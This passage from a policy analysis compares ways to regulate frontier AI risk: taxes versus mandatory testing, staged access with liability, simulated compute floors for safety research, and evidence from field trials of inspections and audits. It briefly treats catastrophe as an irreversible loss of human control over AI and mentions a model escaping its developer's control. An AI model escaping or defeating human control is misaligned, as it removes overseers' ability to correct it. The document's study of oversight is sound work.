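In the supply-chain models, the regulator knows how dangerous the product is. But developers may have private information or opinions about the risk, which causes problems for both taxes and standards. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on expected harm and taxes on realised harm both fail when developers' beliefs about the risk are private.

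Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model is worth 5 to its developer and that an accident would do 100 of harm to other people. Half of all models have a 1 percent chance of causing the accident and half have a 19 percent chance. Society gains from releasing the safer models, which do 1 of expected harm, and loses from releasing the riskier ones, which do 19.

A tax on expected harm requires the regulator to know which kind of model it is taxing. If it charges everyone the average expected harm of 10, no developer releases a model, even a safer one. If it relies on the developers' own estimates, they all have a reason to report 1 percent.

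A tax on realised harm avoids this difficulty if developers judge the risk correctly and can afford to pay, because the developer pays 100 only if the accident happens. But a developer that believes its dangerous model has a 2 percent risk expects to pay only 2 and releases it. To stop this developer, the regulator would have to raise the tax above 250. A competitor that correctly puts its own model's risk at 3 percent would then expect to pay more than 7.5 and hold the model back, although its expected harm is only 3. No single rate suits both developers, and the regulator cannot set separate rates without knowing what each believes. Optimism is a concern because people who think a technology is safe are more likely to go into the business of building it.

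### Permission or a test

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles instead propose a two-stage rule, under which the regulator either permits a release or requires testing first. The decision to test then depends on the regulator's view of the risk, not the developer's.

In the example, suppose that a test costs 1 and reveals whether a model is dangerous. Permitting every release loses society 5 per model on average, and banning them all gains nothing. Testing every model and releasing only the safer ones gains 1 per model. Releasing a dangerous model does a net harm of 14, so the test is worth its cost only if more than one model in 14 is dangerous. If the regulator is confident that the proportion in a class of models is lower, it should permit that class without testing.

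Under the rule, the regulator's problem is to ensure that the test is good, and much of the effort it cannot observe goes into testing. If half of the models are dangerous, the test has to catch at least 86 percent of the dangerous ones to be better than a complete ban. A shallow test that catches three quarters of them loses society 0.75 per model, because it allows too many dangerous releases and still costs money. An optimistic developer may run a shallow test in good faith because it does not expect to find anything. This is a reason to have someone else design the test, or to keep the developer liable for harm after its model passes.

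### Liability and staged access

A regulator can also learn about a model by letting a few people use it before everyone else. Gans (2026), a different author from Gan, studies how to set liability and the timing of access together.

The same invented numbers suggest why the two should be used together. Suppose the developer of a dangerous model has assets of only 20. If it releases the model to everyone, it has a 19 percent chance of losing those assets, an expected loss of 3.8. The release is worth 5 to the developer, so it goes ahead. Liability fails to deter the release because the developer can pay for only a fifth of the harm.

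Now suppose the regulator limits the first release to a tenth of the customers, and both the profit and the harm shrink in proportion. The release is worth 0.5, and an accident does 10 of harm, which the developer can pay in full. It expects to pay 1.9, so it loses 1.4 on average by taking part. The chance of a full release later is worth only about 1 to it on average, which does not make up for the loss. The developer of a safer model expects to pay only 0.1 in the first stage and goes ahead.

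Neither limited access nor liability alone would deter the dangerous developer. The combination uses what the developer knows about its own model, as liability does in Shavell's analysis, and keeps the harm small enough for the developer to pay. It would not deter a sincerely optimistic developer. One that believed the risk was 2 percent would expect to pay 0.2 and would enter the first stage, but the regulator could then learn from any accidents before allowing a wider release.

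Staged access limits only harm that grows with the number of customers, as harm from errors in clinical notes probably does. But a single customer could use a model to plan an attack, and a model that is stolen or escapes its developer's control can do the same damage regardless of how many users it has. Staging also gives a developer a new reason to conceal early accidents, because reporting them would delay its access to the rest of the market.

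## Simulations of a required share of compute for safety research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed its safety compute floor in August 2026, and Gan has simulated similar rules. A floor is appealing because a regulator can count chips more easily than judge a safety test.

### Two floors and a duty to publish

In the AI Futures Project's example, developers must use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. These minimums would take full effect roughly when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, a milestone the group calls the Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for reaching that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The group worked out the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

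Auditors inside the companies could check the customer floor fairly directly. The safety floor would be harder to check, because developers could relabel capability research as safety research. The group proposes making developers publish the code and results of any work they count towards the safety floor. A developer could still use the chips it counts towards that floor for capability research, but it would pay the full cost while its competitors shared the benefits. Auditors would mainly have to check that the developer had published the work, whatever kind of research it was.

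Requiring developers to publish their safety research may make it less useful. Safety experiments are most informative about a company's newest models when they use the same code and methods as those models, but a developer that has to publish everything may keep that code out of its experiments. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt some material, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and ensure that any capability advance was published. Each exception requires some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace.

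The group suggests a starting floor of about 5 percent, low enough that it would not matter much if developers used all of it for capability research. The government would raise the floor once the arrangement was producing safety progress without too much capability progress. According to Gan, Anthropic estimates that it used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. The starting floor might affect what such a company publishes more than how much compute it uses for safety.

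The AI Futures Project also considers a floor without publication. Auditors would decide whether the work was safety research and estimate how much the developer gained from any capability insights. This would keep the experiments relevant, but it depends on distinguishing safety research from other work, which regulators find hard to do.

### From compute to catastrophe

Gan models a single developer during the period between the Automated Coder and an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With no rule, this period lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, and the developer keeps Gan's starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

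The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, so halving its share of compute slows it to 71 percent of its previous pace. Better models also speed up the research tenfold over the whole period.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. Each month it adds

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)],

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising s from 5 to 25 percent, five times as much compute, increases monthly learning by only 62 percent.

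The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its chance per month, the hazard, is

(danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S).

Safety knowledge therefore reduces all later hazard by the same proportion. A month of research at the 5 percent share reduces it by 8.3 percent. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is 75 percent with no rule.

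Slowing capability research gives knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives, but it also means the developer spends longer running each model.

### What the floors achieve

Gan measures the burden of a rule by the services that customers lose. In his main case, they lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the safety share is constant over time, a loss of this size allows it to be 14.8 percent instead of 5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

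Spending the same budget early lowers the chance to 51 percent. The safety share starts at more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent after about 15 months. If the chance with no rule is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Early research protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less, because the developer has less compute then and its models are less useful.

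The government could still start the floor at 5 percent and raise it, as long as it tests the low floor before the Automated Coder arrives and has the full floor ready by then.

Analysts disagree about when to slow development. The AI Futures Project objects to fixed compute shares because most of the extra time they provide comes early. It would prefer to gain time late in the period, when smarter AIs could help with the research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares start dates for a 12-month pause and finds that an immediate start is best under its main assumptions. If safety research became three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge went out of date, the best start would be month 9. Even in that case, starting immediately instead would raise the chance of catastrophe by only 3 percentage points, from 27 to 30 percent.

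The same paper simulates both floors together, with 25 percent of compute for safety, 7.7 percent for capability research and the rest for customers. These shares delay the final milestone by a year, about as long as the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. The table shows how much each part contributes. The first two rows are Gan's results, and the others come from applying his formulas to different shares.

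| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Delay (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0 | 75% |
| Constant safety floor, customers lose 11.5% of services | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 0 | 58% |
| A third of research compute for safety | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 2 | 47% |
| Safety floor of 25% at customers' expense | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 46% |
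| Less capability research, no extra safety research | 7.7% | 5% | 87.3% | 12 | 47% |
| Both floors | 7.7% | 25% | 67.3% | 12 | 16% |

Raising the safety share or slowing capability research alone brings the chance to just under half, and doing both brings it to 16 percent. The two measures reinforce each other because the larger share produces more knowledge each month and the slowdown provides more months. The drop to 16 percent therefore can't be credited to the safety floor alone.

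Gan also tests the two floors in ten versions of the safety technology. The versions vary how productive safety research is, how well its findings carry over to stronger models, whether it also speeds up capability research, and whether danger continues after the final milestone. In each version, Gan adjusts the danger so that the chance of catastrophe with no rule stays at 75 percent. The floors lower that chance by 15 to 71 percentage points.

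The third row of the table is based on a more widely known demand. As Gan notes, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's starting allocation, a third of research compute is 18.3 percent of all compute, which is less than the AI Futures Project's 25 percent but well above the 14.8 percent in Gan's main case. The conversion is rough, because budgets also pay for staff and "ethical use" covers more than safety research.

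### Customers or capability research

Extra compute for safety research has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Under the AI Futures Project's required minimums, all of it comes from capability research, and the share for serving customers rises from 45 percent, Gan's starting figure, to 70 percent.

Gan compares taking compute from capability research with taking it from customers, by how much hazard each removes for a given loss of services. A percentage point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard, because the resulting delay gives safety knowledge more time. But it also postpones the end of the period by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research no longer needs.

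Whether it is cheaper to take compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use all of them, their share would jump to 95 percent, delay would be expensive, and taking compute from customers would be cheaper. If they could use none, taking it from capability research would be cheaper. The two options cost the same when customers' final share is 63.5 percent. Several assumptions can move this break-even point so far that one option is cheaper however many chips customers could use.

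| Change to Gan's main assumptions | Break-even customer share | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 47% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | Capability research |
| Customers give up 34.5% of services | 107% | Capability research |
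| Extra services lose their value to customers faster | 240% | Capability research |
| Extra services lose their value to customers more slowly | 43% | Customers |

The length of the period and the starting chance of catastrophe make little or no difference.

In Gan's model, capability research is the cheaper source of the required safety compute whenever it starts with more than 64 percent of a company's compute. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it is above this threshold. Gan calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

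### What public payment would change

Neither the AI Futures Project nor Gan models a subsidy, so what follows is inference. Gan's model has no prices, and customers are harmed only by losing services. A subsidy that reimbursed the developer for safety compute would leave those losses unchanged, because the same chips would still be used for safety research. Only additional chips could avoid the losses. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so in the short run a government that bought more chips would probably take them from someone else.

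Paying developers to meet the floor would be expensive. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent would have taken about $540 million of that. If the government had paid this amount, and each dollar of public money again caused a loss of $0.30, the economic loss from taxation would have been about $160 million to cover one company for one quarter. As in the toy model, a mandate avoids this public spending, so the case for paying is strongest where the floor would otherwise make a developer leave or close. That is more likely for small developers than for the richest ones.

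A developer whose capability research slowed would fall behind its rivals, so reimbursing the cost of its chips would not fully compensate it. A government would have to pay a great deal to make up for that loss. Applying the minimum safety share of compute to every developer would remove much of the loss without any payment.

Public money may be more useful outside the companies. The AI Futures Project would let developers meet the required share by donating compute to nonprofits that do safety research, and a government could pay the researchers who use it. Gan's results on timing suggest starting such grants early, when each percentage point of the safety share also costs less.

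### A productivity that nobody has measured

These results depend heavily on how much safety research reduces danger, which Gan acknowledges nobody has measured. He derives his figure from an illustrative forecast by the AI Futures Project that a regime of outside risk assessments could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have this effect. The 0.086 in his formula is therefore based on the forecasters' opinion. If they had said 30 or 50 percent instead of 40, the chance of catastrophe with early safety spending would have been 43 or 58 percent instead of 51.

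The outlook is much worse if the danger is as Gan assumes but safety research is less productive. At half the productivity, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 94 to 88 percent. At a quarter, the same share lowers the chance only from 98 to 97 percent.

If safety research achieved nothing, the two floors together would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the developer would spend longer running dangerous models. In that case, a safety floor that took compute only from customers would deprive them of services without changing the danger.

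A regulator could cap the risk itself instead of requiring a particular amount of compute. The AI Futures Project thinks this would probably be the best system eventually, with outside assessors holding each company to a limit such as a 1 percent existential risk per month. It warns that companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and that a hostile government could abuse such subjective judgements more easily than a rule about compute.

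Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a similar cap and a delay of no more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take about 17 of the 30 months the developer has. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could guarantee both.

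He also describes a plan that would keep both promises if productivity were at least 69 percent of his assumed level. The developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its normal development path, using its spare compute for more safety research. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get no services for 30 months, which reduces the services' value over five years by 13 percent.

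With a floor, the delay is known in advance but the risk depends on how productive the safety research turns out to be, while with a cap, the risk is fixed and the delay varies with that productivity. In Gan's simulation, the cap delays development by 12 months at his assumed productivity and by 25 months if productivity is half that.

### Compute without effort

In Gan's formulas, a chip assigned to safety always contributes in the same way, but a real developer could run low-effort experiments that teach it little. If the dedicated research became 55 percent less productive when its share rose from 5 to 25 percent, the developer would learn no faster than before. If customers gave up compute for the 14.8 percent floor, but the developer secretly used all of the increase for capability research and labelled it as safety, the chance of catastrophe under Gan's formulas would be 77 percent,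 higher than with no rule.

Publishing the research would make this kind of relabelling less attractive, and outsiders could see when a developer's research had little substance. But it would also weaken the developer's reason to do good safety research, because competitors could use the results without paying for them. Donating the compute to outside researchers could help, since they build their reputations on what they publish. They would still need access to the newest models, which developers have the most reason to keep to themselves.

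## Field experiments on inspection, auditing and pay for hidden effort

Gan had to assume how much safety research helps. In other industries, researchers have measured what happens when a government inspects companies, audits them or pays them to take care. The most reliable studies assign the policy at random. Regulators usually visit the workplaces that worry them most, so inspected workplaces may have more injuries than others even if inspections prevent many. If a lottery picks which workplaces to inspect, the inspected and uninspected workplaces differ only by luck, so a clear gap in injuries afterwards is probably due to the inspections.

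Field experiments need harms that are common enough to count. Suppose ten AI developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a policy halves that chance for five of them. There is a 47 percent chance that none of the ten will have caused one after ten years, and a single catastrophe would be very weak evidence about the policy's effect. Workplace injuries, pollution and bleeding after childbirth are frequent enough for researchers to compare their rates. Trials in those areas show how people respond to checks and payments, but not how much a similar policy would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

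### Random inspections in California

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied random inspections that California's workplace safety regulator was already conducting. They compared 409 workplaces picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked.

Levine (2012) testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The average injury therefore cost about 19 percent less. This may be because inspections prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones, although a few expensive claims can change such an average considerably. Firms might also report fewer injuries after an inspection without preventing any, but expensive injuries are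 hard to conceal.

The researchers also looked for harm to the firms and found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or survival. A sample of this size could miss a small loss, but the results don't support the idea that inspections ruin employers. Levine told the committee that the inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, many employers had been overlooking precautions that were in their own interest, and inspections may work partly by pointing these out.

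Under the multitask theory, enforcement could have made no difference to injuries, because firms could have fixed what inspectors look at and neglected everything else. Injuries result from hazards of both kinds, so the fall in injuries suggests that any such crowding out was too small to cancel the benefit. Brad Hammock, a lawyer whose firm represents employers, was unimpressed by the finding, and said in *The evidence is in*, an article about the research, that it would have been a bigger story if enforcement had made no difference.

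### Extra inspections in Gujarat

More inspections do not always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants. The regulator could not choose which plants got the extra visits, and compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly.

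In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the treated plants and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, defined as plants emitting five times the legal limit.

Finding the plants furthest over the limit matters because the regulator penalizes them most harshly. In a companion trial on auditors, it issued a closure warning or cut off power in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. A random inspection usually finds a plant that would face little penalty. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as a normal one.

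When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to pollute most. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while the worst might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to model the regulator's choices, and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect.

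The Gujarat and California results differ less than they appear to, because Levine and colleagues compared an inspection with no inspection in California, whereas the Gujarat trial added random visits to a system that already sent inspectors where they were most useful. But the Gujarat regulator still had poor information about pollution, and the trial's researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

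### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this system produced very unreliable reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

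The researchers changed the audit terms for about half of the 473 plants in the trial. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, regardless of the readings. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

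Duflo and her co-authors argue that these changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks (the colleges' repeat readings). Without back-checks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

At plants under the old rules, 7 percent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were above the limit, compared with 59 percent of the back-check readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

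The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from recruiting more honest auditors. Some false reporting remained, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings at these plants were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

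The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average.) The estimate depends partly on several very dirty plants in the control group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, cleaned up.

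Every treated plant got all four changes, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The pollution levels that auditors reported at treated plants jumped when payment for accuracy began, which is some evidence that this payment mattered in its own right. The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after the two years of the trial, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

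### Paying for care or for healthy mothers

Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, randomly assigned maternity care providers in rural Karnataka, India, to one of three groups. The first group earned incentive payments for inputs, meaning following treatment guidelines. The second earned them for outcomes, meaning low rates of severe bleeding after birth, sepsis, pre-eclampsia and newborn deaths. The third received no incentive.

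In the 2019 working-paper version, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues reported that both kinds of payment reduced haemorrhage by about 21 percent. Neither changed the other three outcomes. They had expected little change in two of these, because providers can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia and many causes of newborn death lie outside medical care. Both groups of paid providers used similar methods, such as stocking drugs that reduce bleeding.

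Payments for results averaged 56,812 rupees per provider (about $1,030), compared with 13,850 ($250) for following guidelines. This does not prove that paying for inputs is more efficient, because the researchers did not try a range of rates, and a smaller reward for results might have worked as well. To pay for inputs, the team also had to track 48 indicators of care, and the team says such close checking is not ordinarily possible outside a study.

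When payment depended on results, providers with advanced training in obstetrics and gynaecology reduced haemorrhage rates by 9 percentage points relative to those with only basic training. They also said they had introduced new ways of delivering care. When it depended on inputs, the two groups did equally well. This matches the researchers' model, in which less skilled providers misjudge which treatments work. They don't have to make that judgement if they are paid for following guidelines, while payment for results lets skilled providers use their expertise.

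Mohanan and colleagues tried to prevent providers from neglecting unrewarded work. They chose a narrow field of medicine, covered all of its main tasks in the contracts, and made sending risky patients elsewhere grounds for cancellation. They found no evidence that paid providers had sent such patients away. The trial is therefore good evidence that people respond to both kinds of payment, but weaker evidence about what happens when a contract leaves important work unmeasured. The researchers mention another trial, in rural India, where promoting a childbirth safety checklist improved some of the listed practices but did not significantly improve health.

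### Free insulation and the engineers' forecast

The US Weatherization Assistance Program pays the whole cost of insulation, new furnaces and similar improvements for low-income households, but only when an engineering model predicts that an improvement will save more than it costs. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested those predictions on about 30,000 households in Michigan.

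The researchers could not deny eligible households a federal benefit, so they randomly selected a quarter of the households to receive help with applying and compared their energy use with that of the rest. Dividing the difference in energy use by the difference in take-up essentially gives the effect on households that took part because of the help.

Surprisingly few households accepted free home improvements worth about $5,000. A professional outreach firm made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, many of them automated. Participation rose from less than 1 percent to about 6 percent, at a cost of more than $1,000 for each additional home. To apply, households had to collect utility bills, proof of earnings, property deeds and social security cards for everyone in the home.

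Energy use fell by about 20 percent in the homes that did take part. That was a real help to poor households, but much less than the engineers had forecast.

| | Engineering forecast | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Saving on bills per year | $653 | $232 |
| Annual return if the household had paid | about 12% | −2.3% |
| Cost per ton of carbon dioxide avoided | $38 | $201 |

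The last two rows assume that the improvements last 16 years. Fowlie and colleagues put the annual return to society at −7.8 percent, counting the benefits of cleaner air and a more stable climate and valuing the energy at what it costs to supply. This estimate leaves out the loss from raising taxes to pay for the programme, which would make the return worse.

The researchers visited homes and found no significant difference in indoor temperature, so people turning up the thermostat when heating became cheaper probably does not explain the shortfall. They also found no sign that the programme overpaid for the work or that inexperienced contractors were to blame, although their measure of experience was imperfect. Their best explanation is that the model overestimated the savings. It had overestimated how much gas the homes used before the improvements by more than 25 percent. They add that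 the industry does not routinely measure results afterwards and that its contracts carry no penalty for missing the promised savings. The trial is therefore better evidence that untested forecasts can be wrong than that contractors are careless.

Green Building Advisor's *Is weatherization cost effective* reports that energy experts familiar with such programmes thought the headlines about an early version of the findings were too simple. The Department of Energy has claimed that weatherization has large health benefits, including almost $5,000 per home from preventing deaths. Fowlie and colleagues reply that this figure comes from asking residents whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot, and then making a series of assumptions about deaths.

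Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015) estimated that forecast savings were 2.5 times actual savings, while the later version puts the ratio at more than three. Both versions report a loss to society. Fowlie and colleagues also cite a separate study of home energy improvements, in which gas savings were 29 percent of the forecast.

### Paying for effort, requiring it and checking it

None of these trials gave some firms a subsidy and others a mandate, so they are more useful for deciding how to run each instrument than for choosing between them.

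The California result supports requiring precautions where an inspector can see what is wrong and the company knows how to fix it. Protecting a model against theft is probably the closest match in AI, since an inspector can check who has access to the model. The result also weakens the assumption that enforcement will drive companies away. But California was enforcing ordinary safety rules at workplaces that cannot easily move, and an AI developer might respond differently to a rule that took up a quarter of its compute.

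There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could visit all of them and would need discretion mainly over which models, teams and decisions to examine. US federal safety inspectors can use injury records to decide where to look, and one federal programme targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. An AI regulator has few incident reports to guide it and would depend more on tips from staff or on evaluators inside the company. The Gujarat trials also suggest that checks change little if the violations they find have no serious consequences.

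An AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat plant that chose and paid its own auditor, and this would weaken any subsidy or mandate that relied on the evaluation. Paying evaluators from a central pool would cost little compared with a frontier developer's computing bills. Assigning them at random would be harder, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas probably far fewer organizations can test a frontier model in depth.

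Back-checks, in which a second team tests the same model without seeing the first team's results, could also reveal some hidden effort. If the second team quickly found a dangerous ability that the first had missed, the first search was probably shallow. If it found nothing, that would be weaker evidence that the first search was thorough, because both teams might have missed the same thing.

The maternity trial suggests that governments should pay for results when the people doing the work know more than the government about how to achieve them, as frontier developers usually do. The result must also be something that regulators or researchers running a trial can measure often, such as how long a model's safeguards withstand attack. For smaller developers with little safety expertise, paying for specific tests may work better, if those tests have been shown to be useful.

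The weatherization trial is a warning against subsidizing safety work only because experts expect it to help. A government could hold back part of a grant until an independent team had measured the improvement. It could also build a trial into the subsidy. If more qualified research groups applied for free compute than the government could supply, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare the winners' work with that of the rest.

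## Comparison-group studies of safety subsidies and of mandates used singly

Governments have introduced most safety subsidies and mandates without randomly choosing which firms they would cover, so researchers usually compare how an outcome changed at the firms a policy reached with how it changed at other firms, or at the same firms in other periods. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 6 a year at firms that took a grant, and from 10 to 9 at firms that did not. Researchers would then credit the grant with preventing 3 injuries a year, because the fourth would probably have been avoided without it.

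This works only if the two groups would have changed equally without the grant, and firms that seek a subsidy often differ from those that do not. Some care more about safety and were already improving, while others apply after a bad spell. A firm that averages 5 injuries a year might have 8 in an unlucky year, apply for a grant, and go back to about 5 the next year. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, a grant that did nothing would seem to have prevented 3 injuries.

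Firms cannot choose whether a mandate applies to them, which removes one source of bias. But a mandate often leaves no untreated firms for comparison, and other things may change at the same time as the law.

### Matching grants for safety equipment in Ohio

The Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation, a state agency, insures about two thirds of Ohio's workers against work injuries. Since 1999 it has helped employers buy safety equipment such as lifting tables, slip-resistant flooring and machine guards. In the programme's first decade, the bureau paid two to four dollars for every dollar from the employer, up to $40,000 per grant. *The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2014) studied 468 employers that received grants between 2003 and 2009.

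The researchers compared injury claims among the workers the equipment affected in the two years before it arrived and the two years after. They had no separate group of employers without grants. But employers installed their equipment in different years, so the researchers could estimate how fast claims were falling anyway, about 11 percent a year, and adjust for it.

Claims per hour worked fell by 66 percent beyond that trend, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 42 to 81 percent. Claims involving time off work fell by 78 percent. The overall fall was larger at employers with fewer than 100 workers (80 percent) than at bigger ones (53 percent).

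These effects are far larger than the 9 percent fall in injuries that followed California's random inspections, partly because the California figure covers whole workplaces. The Ohio figures cover only the affected workers, who typically made up 35 percent of the workforce at small employers and 15 percent at large ones.

Regression to the mean may explain some more of the 66 percent fall. For most of the period, employers could get a grant only if they had recently had at least one claim that the equipment could have prevented. If claims arrive at random and a group of workers averages one such claim every two years, the two-year periods in which it qualifies average 1.58 claims. Its claims would then fall by an average of 37 percent afterwards even if the equipment did nothing. For a group that averages three such claims every two years, the fall would be only 5 percent. The Ohio groups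 averaged about four claims of all kinds in the two years before the equipment arrived, so the rule probably accounts for a small part of the 66 percent, although it would have a larger effect on the many groups that were much smaller than average.

Wurzelbacher and colleagues looked for other signs that the fall in claims was a return to normal luck. Claims did not jump in the year before the equipment arrived. They were 50 percent below their starting level in the first year afterwards and 69 percent below it in the second, whereas a return to normal luck should happen all at once. Claims by other workers at the same firms hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the firms were improving generally or hiding claims by assigning them to workers outside the programme. But both years before the grant could have been unlucky, and the researchers accept that this may have contributed to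 the result.

The employers were also volunteers, and the Bureau's staff thought they were unusually committed to safety, so the results are a poor guide to how reluctant firms would respond. The study estimates the effect of the equipment and the help that came with it. That effect is larger than the effect of the subsidy if some employers would have bought the equipment with their own money, and the study does not show how many would have. In Mexico's appliance scheme, about half of the spending went to purchases that people would have made anyway.

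The grants paid for visible effort, since the Bureau's consultants checked that employers had installed the equipment. Hidden effort may have risen too. Claims kept falling by about 17 percent a quarter after installation, although a lifting table should work from the first day. The researchers suggest that the consultant's visit and the regular reporting made employers more attentive to safety in general. In the toy model, this would be a case of negative g, where visible effort makes hidden effort easier. A grant for AI testing tools might have a similar effect if it came with a specialist's review of the company's testing, though a regulator would have no steady flow of injury claims to test this.

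Partly because of this study, Ohio quadrupled the programme's annual budget in 2014. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the programme has since given $75 million to more than 2,500 employers, and Missouri and Texas have developed similar ones.

### Relabelled research in China

Research spending is harder to inspect than the lifting tables the Ohio consultants could look at. A Chinese tax break shows how companies respond when a large reward depends on such spending. Under the InnoCom programme, a company that spends enough of its revenue on research and development (R&D) pays corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of the standard 25. Since 2008 the threshold has been 3 percent of revenue for large firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 6 percent for small ones.

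Because the lower rate applies to all of a firm's profit, a small increase in research spending can save the firm far more in tax than it costs. For example, a hypothetical firm with sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million would spend another 0.3 million to raise its R&D from 2.9 to 3 percent of sales, and would save about 3 million in tax.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to study how firms responded to the tax break. Firms bunch just above the R&D threshold, whereas without the tax break the number of firms should change smoothly across levels of R&D. Small firms bunch only at 6 percent, medium firms only at 4 and large firms only at 3. Large foreign-owned firms, which had other tax breaks until 2008, started to bunch at 3 percent after they lost them. The pattern is hard to explain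 except as a response to the tax break.

Bunching does not show whether the extra research is real, so the researchers used a feature of Chinese accounting, which counts R&D as one part of administrative expenses. The other administrative expenses drop abruptly at the threshold, although a firm that hires more scientists has no obvious reason to spend less on office equipment and business travel at the same time. Among large firms the drop equals 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they need to qualify. No such drop appears at the thresholds for other sizes of firm.

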